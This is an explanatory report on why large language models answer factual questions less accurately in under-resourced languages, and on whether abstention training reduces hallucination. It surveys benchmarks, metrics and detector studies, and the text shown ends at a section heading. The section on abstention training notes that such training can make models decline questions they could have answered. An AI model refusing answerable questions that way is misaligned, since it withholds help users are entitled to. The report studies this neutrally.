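# Knowledge gaps between languages in large language models, and whether training models to abstain reduces hallucination in under-resourced languages

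## Languages, knowledge and abstention in language models

A large language model writes text one fragment at a time, choosing each fragment by how probable it is given the preceding text. The same model can answer a question correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* They asked Meta's Llama 3.3 70B for the capital of Irion County, Texas, whose county seat is Mertzon. The model answered Mertzon in English and German, but Albemarle in Hindi, Harbor Beach in Bengali, and Erie, Pennsylvania, in Urdu.

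The question comes from mTREx, a set of short factual questions that Datta and colleagues made by translating Wikipedia facts from English into the other four languages. They instructed the model to reply briefly, in the language of the question, with only the answer. The three wrong replies are as short and plausible as the two right ones, and each names a real American place. Someone who reads only Bengali cannot tell that the answer "Harbor Beach" is made up.

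A knowledge gap is the difference between a model's factual accuracy in two languages on equivalent questions. One proposal for limiting the harm is to train models to answer "I don't know" when their confidence is low. Proponents expect this to reduce fabrication in the languages where models are least accurate.

### How text in a language becomes knowledge

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the model better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Meta pretrained Llama 3.3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to its *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* (2024). The model learns facts as a by-product of this training. If enough sentences in the text link Irion County to Mertzon, the model will give "Mertzon" a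 high probability after a question about the county's capital. The second stage, fine-tuning, continues training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. Meta fine-tuned Llama 3.3 on model responses and then on human preferences between responses. Fine-tuning strongly affects how a model responds to users, including how readily it answers "I don't know".

Language models learn most facts during pretraining, so the amount of pretraining text in each language matters. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages from which many developers take training text, is often used to estimate this. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) lists the shares for a crawl of early 2025 as 43.37% English, 4.64% Spanish, 4.52% French, 0.66% Arabic, 0.20% Hindi and 0.0009% Yoruba. That is about 217 English pages for every Hindi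 page and about 48,000 for every Yoruba page. These figures are rough because Common Crawl counts each page only under the main language that a detection program finds, and the program can recognise only 160 languages.

The text used to train language models is probably more dominated by English than the web is. Developers seldom publish the breakdown by language, so Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated it. They had each of several freely downloadable models generate 100,000 passages from an empty prompt and counted the languages, assuming that the mix would roughly match the training data. For Llama 2, whose developers did publish a breakdown, the estimated ranking of languages agreed well with the true one (a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement). By this estimate, the models' training data contained a far larger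 share of English than Common Crawl does. Llama 2's training text was about 90% English.

*Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) describes a multilingual training set with 1.7 trillion bytes of German, 130 billion of Hindi, 94 billion of Bengali and 21 billion of Urdu, the other languages in the Irion County example. These byte counts understate the gap between German and the other three, because standard encoding uses one byte for most German letters, two for an Urdu letter and three for a Hindi or Bengali letter.

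Takase and Honda also have evidence that the share matters for knowledge. They compared models on Japanese versions of mathematics and exam questions, and on questions about Japanese culture. Scores on the mathematics and exam questions rose with the total computation spent on training, whatever the language of the text, while scores on the culture questions rose with the computation spent on Japanese text. The fit is loose, since the models came from different developers and differed in many other ways, and Japanese is not a neglected language. Still, the results suggest that a model can learn arithmetic in English and use it in Japanese, but that its knowledge of Japan comes largely from Japanese text.

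A language with little text in the training data is called low-resource or under-resourced, and the label has little to do with how many people speak it. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models*, set the threshold at 0.1% of Common Crawl, which makes Tamil, with 86.7 million speakers, low-resource and Italian, with 66.8 million, high-resource. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, contrast Javanese, which has 68 million speakers but almost no content on the platforms that supply training data, with Icelandic, which has 350,000 speakers and a great deal of content there. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) shows the same mismatch among larger languages, with German accounting for 5.7% of Common Crawl pages and 1.6% of the world's speakers, and Arabic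 for 0.7% of pages and 4.1% of speakers.

Researchers also disagree on which languages count as low-resource. Hindi is above Wang and colleagues' threshold, Ojewale and colleagues class it as medium-resource, and Datta and colleagues group it with the low-resource languages when they present the Irion County example. Besides being scarce, the text available in languages such as Swahili and Burmese is often of poor quality and unrepresentative of their speakers, as Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025) points out.

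A developer's list of supported languages is also a weak guide. Meta lists Hindi and German among the eight languages that Llama 3.3 supports, but the Hindi answer was still wrong. Bengali and Urdu are not on the list, and Microsoft warns on its *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct NIM microservice* page against using the model in unlisted languages without further fine-tuning and safeguards.

### Absent, inaccessible or misunderstood

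Saying that a model "knows" a fact means that it reliably produces the fact when asked. Under this definition, a wrong answer in Bengali can have at least three causes, which call for different remedies.

The fact may be absent from the model, so that it cannot be produced in any language, perhaps because it appeared too rarely in the training text or not at all. Rephrasing or translating the question will not help. The model should decline to answer, or look the answer up in an outside source if it has one.

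A fact may also be inaccessible, meaning that the model produces it in one language but not in another. To create this condition, Wang and colleagues had a model write 100 questions and answers about an imaginary future (for example, that individuals track their health in 2048 by genetic analytics). They checked that GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, could not already answer the questions, then fine-tuned it on the English versions. It answered 97% correctly when asked in English with new wording, but only 19% in Zulu. The model had certainly learned the facts, and had learned them in English, so the failure was in cross-lingual transfer, the use in one language of something learned in another. Abstaining would be safe here, but it would withhold answers the model knows. It is better to ask the model in English and translate the answer back.

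The third possibility is that the model misread the question. It may then give a good answer to a different question, and its confidence in that answer may be well founded, so a rule to decline when unsure will not catch the mistake. Asking the user to rephrase might. Sometimes the error is in the test question itself. Datta and colleagues found that translation programs turned the company name Future Shop into the Hindi for "shop of the future", and knowing about the company would not help a model given that translation.

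In practice the causes are hard to tell apart. Some of the 81% that GPT-4o-mini missed in Zulu may be questions it could not read, although Wang and colleagues report that it answered most of a separate set of common-sense questions correctly across their languages. The Irion County example is a little clearer. The English and German answers show that the model has the fact. German was an easy test, though, because the question keeps the words "Irion County" and the answer is spelled the same way, whereas Hindi, Bengali and Urdu spell the county's name by sound in another script. All three wrong answers are American places, which suggests that the model understood what sort of thing the question was about but failed to connect the respelled name with Mertzon. That looks more like inaccessible knowledge than misunderstanding, though one question is not enough to be sure.

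### Declining, and how to score it

A hallucination is a fluent answer that is false or unsupported. Each study needs a test for identifying one. Datta and colleagues count a short answer as a hallucination whenever it does not contain the reference answer. Under that rule, "I don't know" would also count as a hallucination, so a model could not improve its score by admitting ignorance. Studies of abstention therefore have to count right, wrong and declined answers separately.

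The word "abstention" also needs narrowing. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), uses it for any refusal to answer and distinguishes three grounds: the question may be unanswerable, the model may not know the answer, or answering may do harm. The survey represents these with scores between 0 and 1 for whether the question *x* has an answer, how confident the model is in its response *y*, written *c*(*x*, *y*), and whether the question and response are acceptable by human values. The system declines if any score is zero.

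Only the second ground for refusing, ignorance, is relevant to knowledge gaps. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still have the method in its weights, so its refusal is not evidence that it can identify gaps in its knowledge. But both kinds of refusal may begin "I'm sorry, I can't answer that", and researchers often detect refusals by matching key phrases. A count that doesn't separate the two will therefore overstate how well a cautious model identifies those gaps. In the narrower sense, abstention means declining because the model lacks the knowledge, as when it replies to the Bengali question about Irion County that it is not sure of the capital.

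Suppose that a model gets 100 questions in Bengali and may decline any of them. In a separate run researchers make it answer all 100, to see what it would have said. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Model answers | Model declines |
|---|---|---|
| Its answer is, or would have been, right | 40 | 10 |
| Its answer is, or would have been, wrong | 30 | 20 |

Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers, here 70%. The ten questions in the top right are false abstentions, which the model declined although it would have answered them correctly. Abstain accuracy is the share of questions that the model either answered correctly or declined when it would have been wrong, here 40 plus 20 out of 100, or 60%.

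The hallucination rate depends on the denominator. If a model is asked 100 questions and gives 40 correct answers, 30 false answers and 30 refusals, it hallucinates on 30% of the questions asked but in 43% of the answers given. If it had answered every question, both rates would have been 50%, so declining removed 20 false answers but also 10 correct ones. A model that declined every question would never hallucinate but would be useless, so a fall in hallucinations means little without the coverage, the share of questions answered. The hallucination gap, which is the difference in hallucination rate between two languages, also has to be read with the denominator and coverage in mind.

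To abstain on the right questions, a model needs a signal of which answers are likely to be wrong. The usual signal is a confidence score, which is judged separately on calibration and ranking. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives 80% confidence to each of a hundred Bengali answers, about eighty are right. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

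A model's confidence scores can rank right answers above wrong ones and still be poorly calibrated. A model that assigned 90% confidence to every right answer and 89% to every wrong one would have an AUROC of 1, but very poor calibration if many of its answers were wrong. This would be easy to fix, because a cut-off between 89% and 90% would separate the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly. But if scores run higher or lower in Bengali than in English, a cut-off chosen on English questions may fail in Bengali, even if the ranking within each language is good.

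Besides the text a model writes, its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output, can be used to estimate confidence. Researchers do this by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the activations. Datta and colleagues trained such probes in all five of their languages. Given the activations at the first token of the Bengali answer about Irion County, such a probe estimates whether the answer will be false.

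### Two things that "teaching to abstain" has meant

The claim is that models taught to decline to answer when unsure would hallucinate less in low-resource languages. Researchers have used "teaching" to mean two different things, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the other.

The first approach leaves the model unchanged and adds a procedure at answering time that decides whether the user sees the answer. The procedure may compare a confidence score with a cut-off, or sample several answers to the same question and decline if they disagree. It may also have the model review its proposed answer, in some versions with feedback written in several languages. Without the procedure, Llama 3.3 will name Harbor Beach again. Many of these procedures require extra computation on every question, but an operator can adjust them without retraining, for instance by setting a stricter cut-off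 for Urdu than for German.

The second is abstention training, which changes the model's weights. Wen and colleagues describe a common method in which researchers find the questions a model gets wrong, replace its wrong answers with "I don't know", and fine-tune the model on the result. Other researchers reward the model for admitting ignorance rather than giving a false answer. The trained model can then abstain without any external system, but its behaviour depends on the training data. Wen and colleagues found that researchers disagree about whether a model that learns to abstain in one subject will also do so in another, and they warn that such training can make models decline questions they could have answered.

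If the "I don't know" examples are all in English, a Bengali speaker benefits only if the habit of declining transfers to Bengali. Wang and colleagues' Zulu result shows how badly a fact can transfer. Declining may transfer better, since the model doesn't need to recall a particular name to do it, but this has to be tested in the under-resourced languages themselves.

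## Tests that ask the same questions in different languages

The Irion County question comes from a parallel test, which puts the same questions to a model in two or more languages. The difference between the scores in two languages reflects the model's knowledge only if nothing but the language changes. Both versions must cover the same facts, or one language may get easier questions. The translation must be as clear as the original, and the marking equally strict. The answer format also matters, because a model that has to write a name in Yoruba may have the right answer but misspell it, which can't happen if it only picks one of four lettered options.

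The two scores do not tell the whole story. On each question the model may be right in both languages, only in English, only in the other language, or in neither. Let *b* be the share of questions that it gets right only in English, and *c* the share that it gets right only in the other language. Questions that it gets right in both add equally to both scores, so

accuracy in English − accuracy in the other language = *b* − *c*.

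If *b* and *c* are both 12%, the accuracy gap is zero, even though the model answers 24% of the questions correctly in only one language. Together, *b* and *c* include questions where the model has the knowledge but can't access it in one of the languages, along with lucky guesses and misread questions. The questions it misses in both languages include those where it lacks the knowledge.

### Fill-in-the-blank probes

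The early multilingual tests were designed for models that filled in missing words. Zhengbao Jiang and colleagues published X-FACTR in 2020, and Nora Kassner, Philipp Dufter and Hinrich Schütze published Multilingual LAMA, or mLAMA, in 2021. mLAMA covers 53 languages and takes its facts mostly from Wikidata, a database of statements such as a person's place of birth. A template like "[X] was born in [Y]" turns each statement into a sentence, and the model has to supply Y. On both tests, accuracy varied a great deal with the language of the question.

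In 2023 Jirui Qi, Raquel Fernández and Arianna Bisazza used a version of mLAMA to study consistency, or how similarly a model ranks the same candidate answers in different languages. A model can be consistent without being accurate, for example if it names the same wrong town in every language.

mLAMA combined templates and names that had been translated separately, which often produced bad grammar. For example, a Slavic template with the masculine form of "was born" is wrong for a woman such as the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya. The Czech template for "The capital of [X] is [Y]" used the word for financial capital instead of the word for a capital city. Semenov and Sennrich (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, measured the effect of such errors on Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta. They compared the mLAMA sentences with versions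 that Google Translate had translated as whole sentences. They counted a fact as known if the model gave the right ending a higher probability than any of up to 50 wrong ones.

With whole-sentence translation, the share of known facts rose from 55% to 79% in Indonesian, from 59% to 77% in Vietnamese and from 58% to 67% in Czech. It barely changed in Spanish and Croatian. On the Czech question about capital cities, it rose from 52% to 89%. Some of these gains came from clarifications that Google Translate sometimes added, for example that "The Pianist" is a film. Still, the English sentences don't have the faults that whole-sentence translation fixes, so gaps measured with mLAMA and its descendants are probably too wide. Correcting for this is difficult because Semenov and Sennrich found no clear relation between the size of the effect and the language's share of the training text.

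### Facts with an article in only one language

Translated lists of facts have another weakness. Many of the facts are famous, and a model may have learned them separately in each language, so a correct answer in Hindi isn't necessarily evidence of transfer from another language. In *ECLEKTIC*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that would appear in only one language of a model's training data. One example is Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt into German. He has an article in the German Wikipedia but not in the Wikipedias of the other 11 languages they tested.

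One test uses 100 articles sampled from each of 12 language editions of Wikipedia as of July 2023. Each article had no counterpart in the other 11 languages and at least 100 views that year. Google's Gemini wrote a question and answer from the opening sentences of each article. Human annotators removed questions about general knowledge and added missing details to vague ones, such as specifying the Israeli version in a Hebrew question about the television series "Survivor". The questions and answers were then machine-translated, and other annotators corrected the translations and dropped questions that made no sense in another language, such as those about the meaning of a word. This left 384 questions, each in all 12 languages.

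The language of the original article is the source language, and a language into which the team translated the question is a target language. Goldman and colleagues calculate two scores:

overall success = answers right in both source and target ÷ all questions asked

transfer score = answers right in both source and target ÷ questions right in the source

A model that has learned few facts can still have a high transfer score if it can recall them in every language. Its overall success also depends on how many facts it has learned.

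Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest overall success rate of the eight models tested, at 41.6%. Its transfer score was 65.0%, meaning that when it could give a fact in the source language, it failed to give the same fact in another language about a third of the time. GPT-4o had the highest transfer score, 67.0%. Four smaller open-weight (publicly downloadable) models had transfer scores between 17% and 40%.

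Facts transferred much more easily between languages with the same script. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, the transfer rate ranged from 23.5% (Portuguese to Japanese) to 100% (German to Indonesian, which are unrelated but both use the Latin alphabet). The rate also depended on direction. Facts from Hindi articles transferred to other languages 78.6% of the time on average, while facts from other languages transferred to Hindi only 59.6% of the time.

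Goldman and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, a smaller model, increasing amounts of help. Its overall success rate was 34.5% without any. Telling it to use what it knew in other languages made almost no difference (35.3%). Naming the source language raised the rate to 41.4%, and adding the title of the Wikipedia article raised it to 47.4%. When they supplied the passage, still in the source language, the rate reached 94.3%. The model could therefore connect a question in the target language to a passage in the source language, but it could not reliably retrieve the fact from its own weights.

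The test assumes that a topic without a Wikipedia article in a language is also rare in the rest of the training text in that language, which won't always be true. A Spanish-language film site may well mention Tobias Meister, and then a correct Spanish answer would look like transfer even though the model had read it in Spanish. Controlling the training text is a stricter method. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) trained a model without any Persian text about the people and things in the test questions, and the model's transfer score from English to Persian was 39.9%.

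Newer models do better on Goldman and colleagues' questions. In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) report transfer scores of 78.0% for Gemini 3 Flash, 70.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. They used a different prompt and grading models, so the size of the improvement since 2025 is only approximate.

They also argue that the transfer score exaggerates progress, because a model's answers vary between attempts. Suppose a model answers correctly on a random half of its attempts in every language. Its transfer score is only 50%, because it gets half of the questions it answered correctly in the source language wrong in the target language. If it becomes equally more reliable in every language, its transfer score rises even though it already performed equally well in all of them.

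Bajpai and colleagues therefore put each question to the model ten times in each language. For each question, they measure the share of right answers in the source language, *s*, and the average share in the target languages, *t*. They then fit the line *t* = *m* × *s* through all the questions and use its slope, *m*, as their score. If *m* is 1, questions that the model gets right on 80% of attempts in the source language are also right on about 80% of attempts elsewhere. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash, the transfer score rose from 66% to 78%, but *m* rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, a difference within the margin of error. Most of the apparent progress in transfer was therefore better recall in general. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of the gap on these questions comes from unstable answers rather than missing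 knowledge.

The slope also confirms that script matters, but only for facts. Averaged over 20 models, *m* was 0.79 for languages with the same script and 0.62 for languages with different scripts. On translated mathematics problems, the two figures were 0.90 and 0.89. Takase and Honda's Japanese results suggest the same contrast between mathematics and factual knowledge.

### Local knowledge in 91 languages

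The 12 languages in those tests include Hindi and Hebrew but not Bengali, Swahili or Yoruba. MultiLoKo (Dieuwke Hupkes and Nikolay Bogoychev, 2025) has questions of regional interest in 31 languages. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) is by far the widest test, with over 220,000 questions from 86 countries in 91 languages, 32 of them African. Native speakers and regional associations helped to collect the questions from school and university exams, professional certifications and licence tests. About 78% had not been published before as test data for models. Every question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%.

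OpenAI's GPT-5.5 translated all the questions into English and sorted them by the kind of regional knowledge they require. Region-agnostic questions have the same answer everywhere. Region-conditional questions, such as what the voting age is, have answers that depend on the country. Region-anchored questions are about a particular place, but their answers are widely documented, including in English. Region-embedded questions have answers found mostly in local sources. The table gives the average accuracy of the four commercial models that Romanou and colleagues call frontier models: Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7.

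| Kind of question | Example of a topic | Original language | English version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | A law of physics | 77.2% | 75.2% |
| Region-conditional | The voting age | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| Region-anchored | A major event in a country's history | 83.8% | 81.7% |
| Region-embedded | A traditional musical instrument | 69.3% | 60.8% |

In the original languages, accuracy is 14.5 points lower on region-embedded questions than on region-anchored ones. The drop averages 14.4 points for open-weight models and exceeds 20 for some of them. Good results on the history that English encyclopedias cover are therefore a poor guide to what a model knows about local music, food or customs.

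These two kinds of question are hard to separate, however. GPT-5.5 classified them by whether English sources cover the fact, and nobody checked its classifications against a count of such sources. When two human annotators sorted a sample of 100 questions, they agreed with each other on 76 and with GPT-5.5 on about 80. Region-embedded questions may also be harder for other reasons, such as coming from more advanced exams.

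Romanou and colleagues warn against comparing accuracy between languages, because each language has its own exams. A gap between 90% in Nepali and 45% in Ewe might partly reflect easier Nepali exams. A score close to 25% is still informative without such a comparison. In Oromo, an Ethiopian language, Gemini 3.5 Flash answered only 23% correctly, and the best model in that language, the small Gemma 3-4B, got 27%. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average over all languages, but another model beat it in 36 of the 91.

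The next table compares each model's results on the same questions in the original language and in English, with all three kinds of regional question combined. Romanou and colleagues publish each model's accuracy in both versions and the share of questions it answered correctly in only one. The other two columns follow from these figures by subtraction.

| Model | Right in both | Only in the original | Only in English | Right in neither |
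|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65% | 14% | 4% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65% | 12% | 4% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 12% | 7% | 20% |
| Gemma 3-27B (open-weight) | 44% | 13% | 12% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1-8B (open-weight) | 20% | 13% | 24% | 43% |

Gemma 3-27B scores almost the same in the original languages (56.2%) as in English (55.6%), but it gets a quarter of the questions right in only one of the two languages. Some of this is luck, because a model that guesses independently in each language will be right in exactly one of them 37.5% of the time. But guessing favours neither language, so it can't explain why Gemini 3.5 Flash is right only in the original language more than three times as often as only in English.

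Romanou and colleagues looked for facts that models in general lack by pooling the answers of 23 models and finding the questions on which the pool did no better than chance in either language. This was true of 13.6% of region-anchored and region-embedded questions. The share was 34% for Ghana and 30% for Nigeria, each with more than 5,000 such questions. It was higher for Qatar and Israel, but based on only a few hundred questions.

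They regard these questions as the most likely cases of models lacking the knowledge. But models could also fail them because they read the language badly. If GPT-5.5 cannot read a question in Idoma, a Nigerian language, its English translation will be wrong, and other models will then fail on both versions whatever they know. GPT-5.5 was the best model in Idoma, but answered only 47% of the questions correctly. The figures for Ghana and Nigeria may therefore include many questions that the models never properly understood. On about half of the Ghanaian questions in this group, the models did significantly worse than chance. This means they tended to pick the same wrong option, perhaps because of a shared misconception or an error in the translation or the answer key.

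### Does the original language help?

On regional questions, all four frontier models were more accurate in the original language than in English, by 4.3 to 9.7 points. Eighteen of the 20 open-weight models (counting one twice, with and without written-out reasoning) were more accurate in English, by up to 11.0 points; the exceptions were Gemma 3-27B and Gemma 4-31B. The pattern held across many languages. Romanou and colleagues tested each combination of model and language separately and found a statistically significant difference in 210 of the 355 frontier combinations, 208 of which favoured the original language. Of the 855 significant differences among the open-weight models, 674 favoured English.

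This result suggests that frontier models retrieve local facts best in the language they learned them in. If so, following the advice to ask in English and translate the answer back would make these models less accurate on local questions. But the English versions of the questions are machine translations that nobody fully checked, and bad translations would also lower the English score.

Region-agnostic questions can test this, because a strong model should answer a question about a law of physics equally well in any language. Three of the four frontier models scored lower in English on these questions too: Gemini 3.5 Flash by 5.6 points, GPT-5.5 by 2.7 and Claude Opus 4.7 by 1.0. GPT-5.4-mini scored 1.1 points higher. Local knowledge cannot explain those losses, and faulty translation is the most obvious possible cause. The largest subject in the collection is language and linguistics,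 with 28,000 questions, and a question about a language's grammar may no longer make sense when translated into English. Goldman and colleagues removed such questions from their test.

If translation lowers scores by about the same amount on every kind of question, subtracting the region-agnostic loss leaves the true benefit of the original language, which is between 3.9 and 5.4 points for the four models. As one would expect, the benefit is concentrated in region-embedded questions, where the original language is ahead by 8.5 points on the averages in the first table. It is ahead by 2.1 points on region-anchored questions and 2.0 on region-agnostic ones, so region-anchored facts, which are well documented in English, get no extra benefit.

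Models would show that pattern if they stored local facts with the local language, but also if the names of dishes, rituals and instruments were the hardest words to translate. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to have fluent speakers correct the English versions of the region-embedded questions and then put them to the models again. For now, the original language's advantage on widely documented facts looks like a translation effect, and its advantage on local facts is plausible but unproven.

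The open-weight models' advantage in English can be explained more simply by their general weakness in the original languages. Most of them also did much better in English on region-agnostic questions. Llama 3.1-8B scored 53.8% on these in English and 37.5% in the original languages, a wider gap than on regional questions. Poor translation would lower the English scores, so the results, if anything, understate these models' weakness in the original languages.

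Romanou and colleagues separate this general weakness from inaccessible regional knowledge. Of the questions each model answers correctly in English, they calculate the share it gets wrong in the original language, separately for regional and region-agnostic questions. For Llama 3.1-8B, the shares are 57.5% for regional questions and 54.2% for region-agnostic ones. Only the 3.3-point difference might reflect regional knowledge that the model can use in English but not in the other language. The largest such difference for any model was 5.8 points, and for four of the open-weight models it was negative. So most of what these models lose outside English has to do with handling the language in general. Larger open-weight models were more accurate on region-agnostic questions, but there was no reliable sign that they had a smaller gap.

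All of these figures come from multiple-choice questions, where a model always has an answer to pick. They measure models' knowledge, but not how often a model would invent an answer if it could also abstain.

### Understanding separated from recall

In each of the tests above, a model has to understand a question and recall a fact. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) removed the need for recall by giving the model a text that contains the answer. They varied only the language of that text and kept the questions and answers in English, so the model never had to write in a language it handles badly.

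The texts came from the online library of the Jehovah's Witnesses, chosen because human translators had translated them into many languages that other tests leave out. The main experiment used 150 articles in English, Portuguese and 16 other languages, from Icelandic to Fon and Aymara. Five models read each article and answered questions that required some inference. Answers were scored with Token-F1, which measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and a reference answer. If *P* is the share of the answer's words that are in the reference, and *R* is the share of the reference's words that are in the answer, the score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). It ranges from 0, when the two share no words, to 1, when they contain the same words.

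The models scored 0.456 with the English articles and, on average, 0.078 (about 17%) less with the articles in other languages. The gap tended to be wider for languages with fewer digital resources (a rank correlation of −0.59 across the 16 languages), with exceptions such as Swahili, which had a smaller gap than Portuguese. The gap was slightly larger for articles published after the models' training data ended, so memory of the English articles is unlikely to be the main cause.

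Scarce data explains little of this gap, however. Portuguese has plenty of training text, yet its gap was 0.061, and the other 16 languages were only 0.016 worse on average. Part of the gap may come from the scoring. A model that reads an English article can copy its wording, which will often match the English reference answer. After reading the same article in Portuguese, it has to choose its own English words, and Token-F1 penalises a correct answer that is worded differently.

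da Silva and Eicher therefore also asked people to compare pairs of answers by the same model to the same question. In 61.6% of the 138 cases with a clear choice, they preferred the answer based on the article in the better-resourced language. The raters agreed poorly when they scored answers one at a time, but the direction is the same. Models do seem to understand texts somewhat less well in under-resourced languages. The choice of religious articles may hide part of the problem, since translated religious texts are often among the few long texts available in a small language, and models may read them better than they would read a newspaper.

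In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead kept the texts fixed and changed the language of the question. They gave models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali, and asked about a fact that appeared only in the non-English article. To rule out recall, they used facts more recent than each model's training data and discarded any question the model could answer without the articles. Closed models, available only through their developers' services, found the fact almost equally often whichever language the question was in. Three small open-weight models did 12 to 18 points worse when the question was in English.

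In a second version, Ki and colleagues altered the English article so that it contradicted the other one, for instance by changing a date. The models then tended to follow the article in the language of the question, so the same question asked in Bengali and in English could get different answers from the same two articles.

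## How often models invent answers, and decline to answer, in each language

An accuracy score counts a declined question the same as a false answer, although only the false answer misleads the user. Many users' questions also need a paragraph-long answer, which can mix true and invented statements. To measure how much false text users receive in each language, researchers have to examine models' free-form answers, but there are far too many to check by hand in dozens of languages.

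### Estimating false text with a detector

Large studies therefore use a detector, a second model trained to mark the false parts of an answer. It compares the answer with a reference text, usually a Wikipedia article, and labels each token as supported or unsupported. Unlike the probes that Datta and colleagues trained on a model's activations, it uses only the finished text. Training a detector takes thousands of answers with the false words labelled, and most such datasets are in English. For other languages, researchers machine-translate the English examples or have a language model insert errors into correct text and record where they are.

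ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, did both. They took about 30,000 English training examples with planted errors, translated them into 30 languages and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to find the errors. Their definition of a hallucination is broad. Besides wrong names and invented events, it includes opinions and claims that the reference article neither confirms nor denies.

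To check the detector, the researchers had GPT-4 answer 300 questions in each language and then plant errors in its own answers. In Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, people also marked the errors by hand. For each language, the researchers measured the detector's precision (the share of flagged tokens that are false) and recall (the share of false tokens that it flags). In German, its precision was 92% when measured against GPT-4's record of its planted errors, but 58% when measured against the human labels.

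Because the detector makes mistakes of both kinds, ul Islam and colleagues correct its raw count:

hallucination rate = (precision × flagged tokens) ÷ (recall × all tokens)

Suppose a model writes 100,000 tokens of Turkish and the detector flags 9,000 of them as false. If the detector's precision is 80%, about 7,200 of those are actually false. If its recall is 60%, those 7,200 are 60% of all the false tokens, so the text contains about 12,000 false tokens, or 12%.

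They then drew articles from each language's own Wikipedia and had GPT-4 write 51,133 questions answerable from them. Eleven open-weight models from six families, none larger than 9 billion parameters, answered the questions. Averaged over the 30 languages, between 7% and 12% of a model's tokens were false. Models with up to 3 billion parameters hallucinated more overall than those with 7 to 9 billion, although in Google's Gemma family the larger model hallucinated slightly more.

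Models whose developers list more supported languages also had higher rates. Gemma, officially an English model, had the lowest rate, and the correlation with the number of supported languages was 0.88. This correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because its p-value of 0.049 is what five data points would give, and model families differ in many ways besides the number of languages they cover.

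Ul Islam and colleagues found no correlation across the 30 languages between the hallucination rate and either a language's share of Common Crawl or the size of its Wikipedia. Sindhi, whose Wikipedia has only 18,000 articles, had the lowest rate, at 5.8%, and Hebrew had the highest, at 16.8%. The models wrote longer answers in the languages they handle better, so users of those languages received more false words in total, though false words did not make up a larger share of the answers.

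### How far to trust the 30-language estimate

The comparison between Hebrew and Sindhi depends heavily on the correction. The detector caught only 33% of the errors GPT-4 planted in Hebrew, against 69% in Sindhi, so the formula multiplies the Hebrew count by 2.5 and the Sindhi count by only 1.2. Before the correction, the detector flagged roughly 6.7% of Hebrew tokens and 4.9% of Sindhi tokens. Most of the threefold difference between the two languages therefore comes from an estimate, based on the planted errors, of how well the detector works in Hebrew.

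Planted errors are also much denser than natural ones. GPT-4 inserted nearly 42,000 false passages into about 9,000 answers, or between four and five in each. A detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on how common errors are. If a detector flags 80% of false tokens and 5% of true ones, 87% of its flags will be correct in a text where 30% of the tokens are false, but only 46% will be where 5% are false. Precision measured on GPT-4's altered answers is therefore probably too high for ordinary answers. This would inflate the estimated rates in every language, especially those where the detector raises the most false alarms.

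ul Islam and colleagues reply to doubts about the planted errors that only the ratio of precision to recall affects the result. In the five languages with human labels, they calculated the rates both ways and found a correlation of 0.83 between the two sets. But both sets start from the same counts of flagged tokens, so they would correlate to some extent whatever the labels were. The human labels were not fully independent either, since the team hired only annotators who reached 40% agreement with GPT-4's labels in a trial. Replacing GPT-4's labels with the human ones lowers the German rates by about a quarter and raises the Arabic ones by about a tenth, enough to change the order of languages that are a few points apart.

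The choice of languages further limits the finding. Ul Islam and colleagues wanted to include Amharic, Aymara, Hausa and Tamil, but even GPT-4 and Gemini wrote these languages too poorly to produce test data. The study therefore omits the languages in which models are weakest. It also omits English, so it can't show how much more or less models hallucinate in other languages than in English. The questions also differ between languages because they come from each language's own Wikipedia. The Sindhi articles long enough and edited often enough to qualify may cover better-known subjects than the Hebrew ones.

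The lack of a correlation is some evidence that scarce training text does not by itself raise the share of false words. If it did, some difference should appear between French and Sindhi. But detector errors this large could easily hide a moderate effect, and the result is not evidence about Hausa.

### Higher rates in Icelandic

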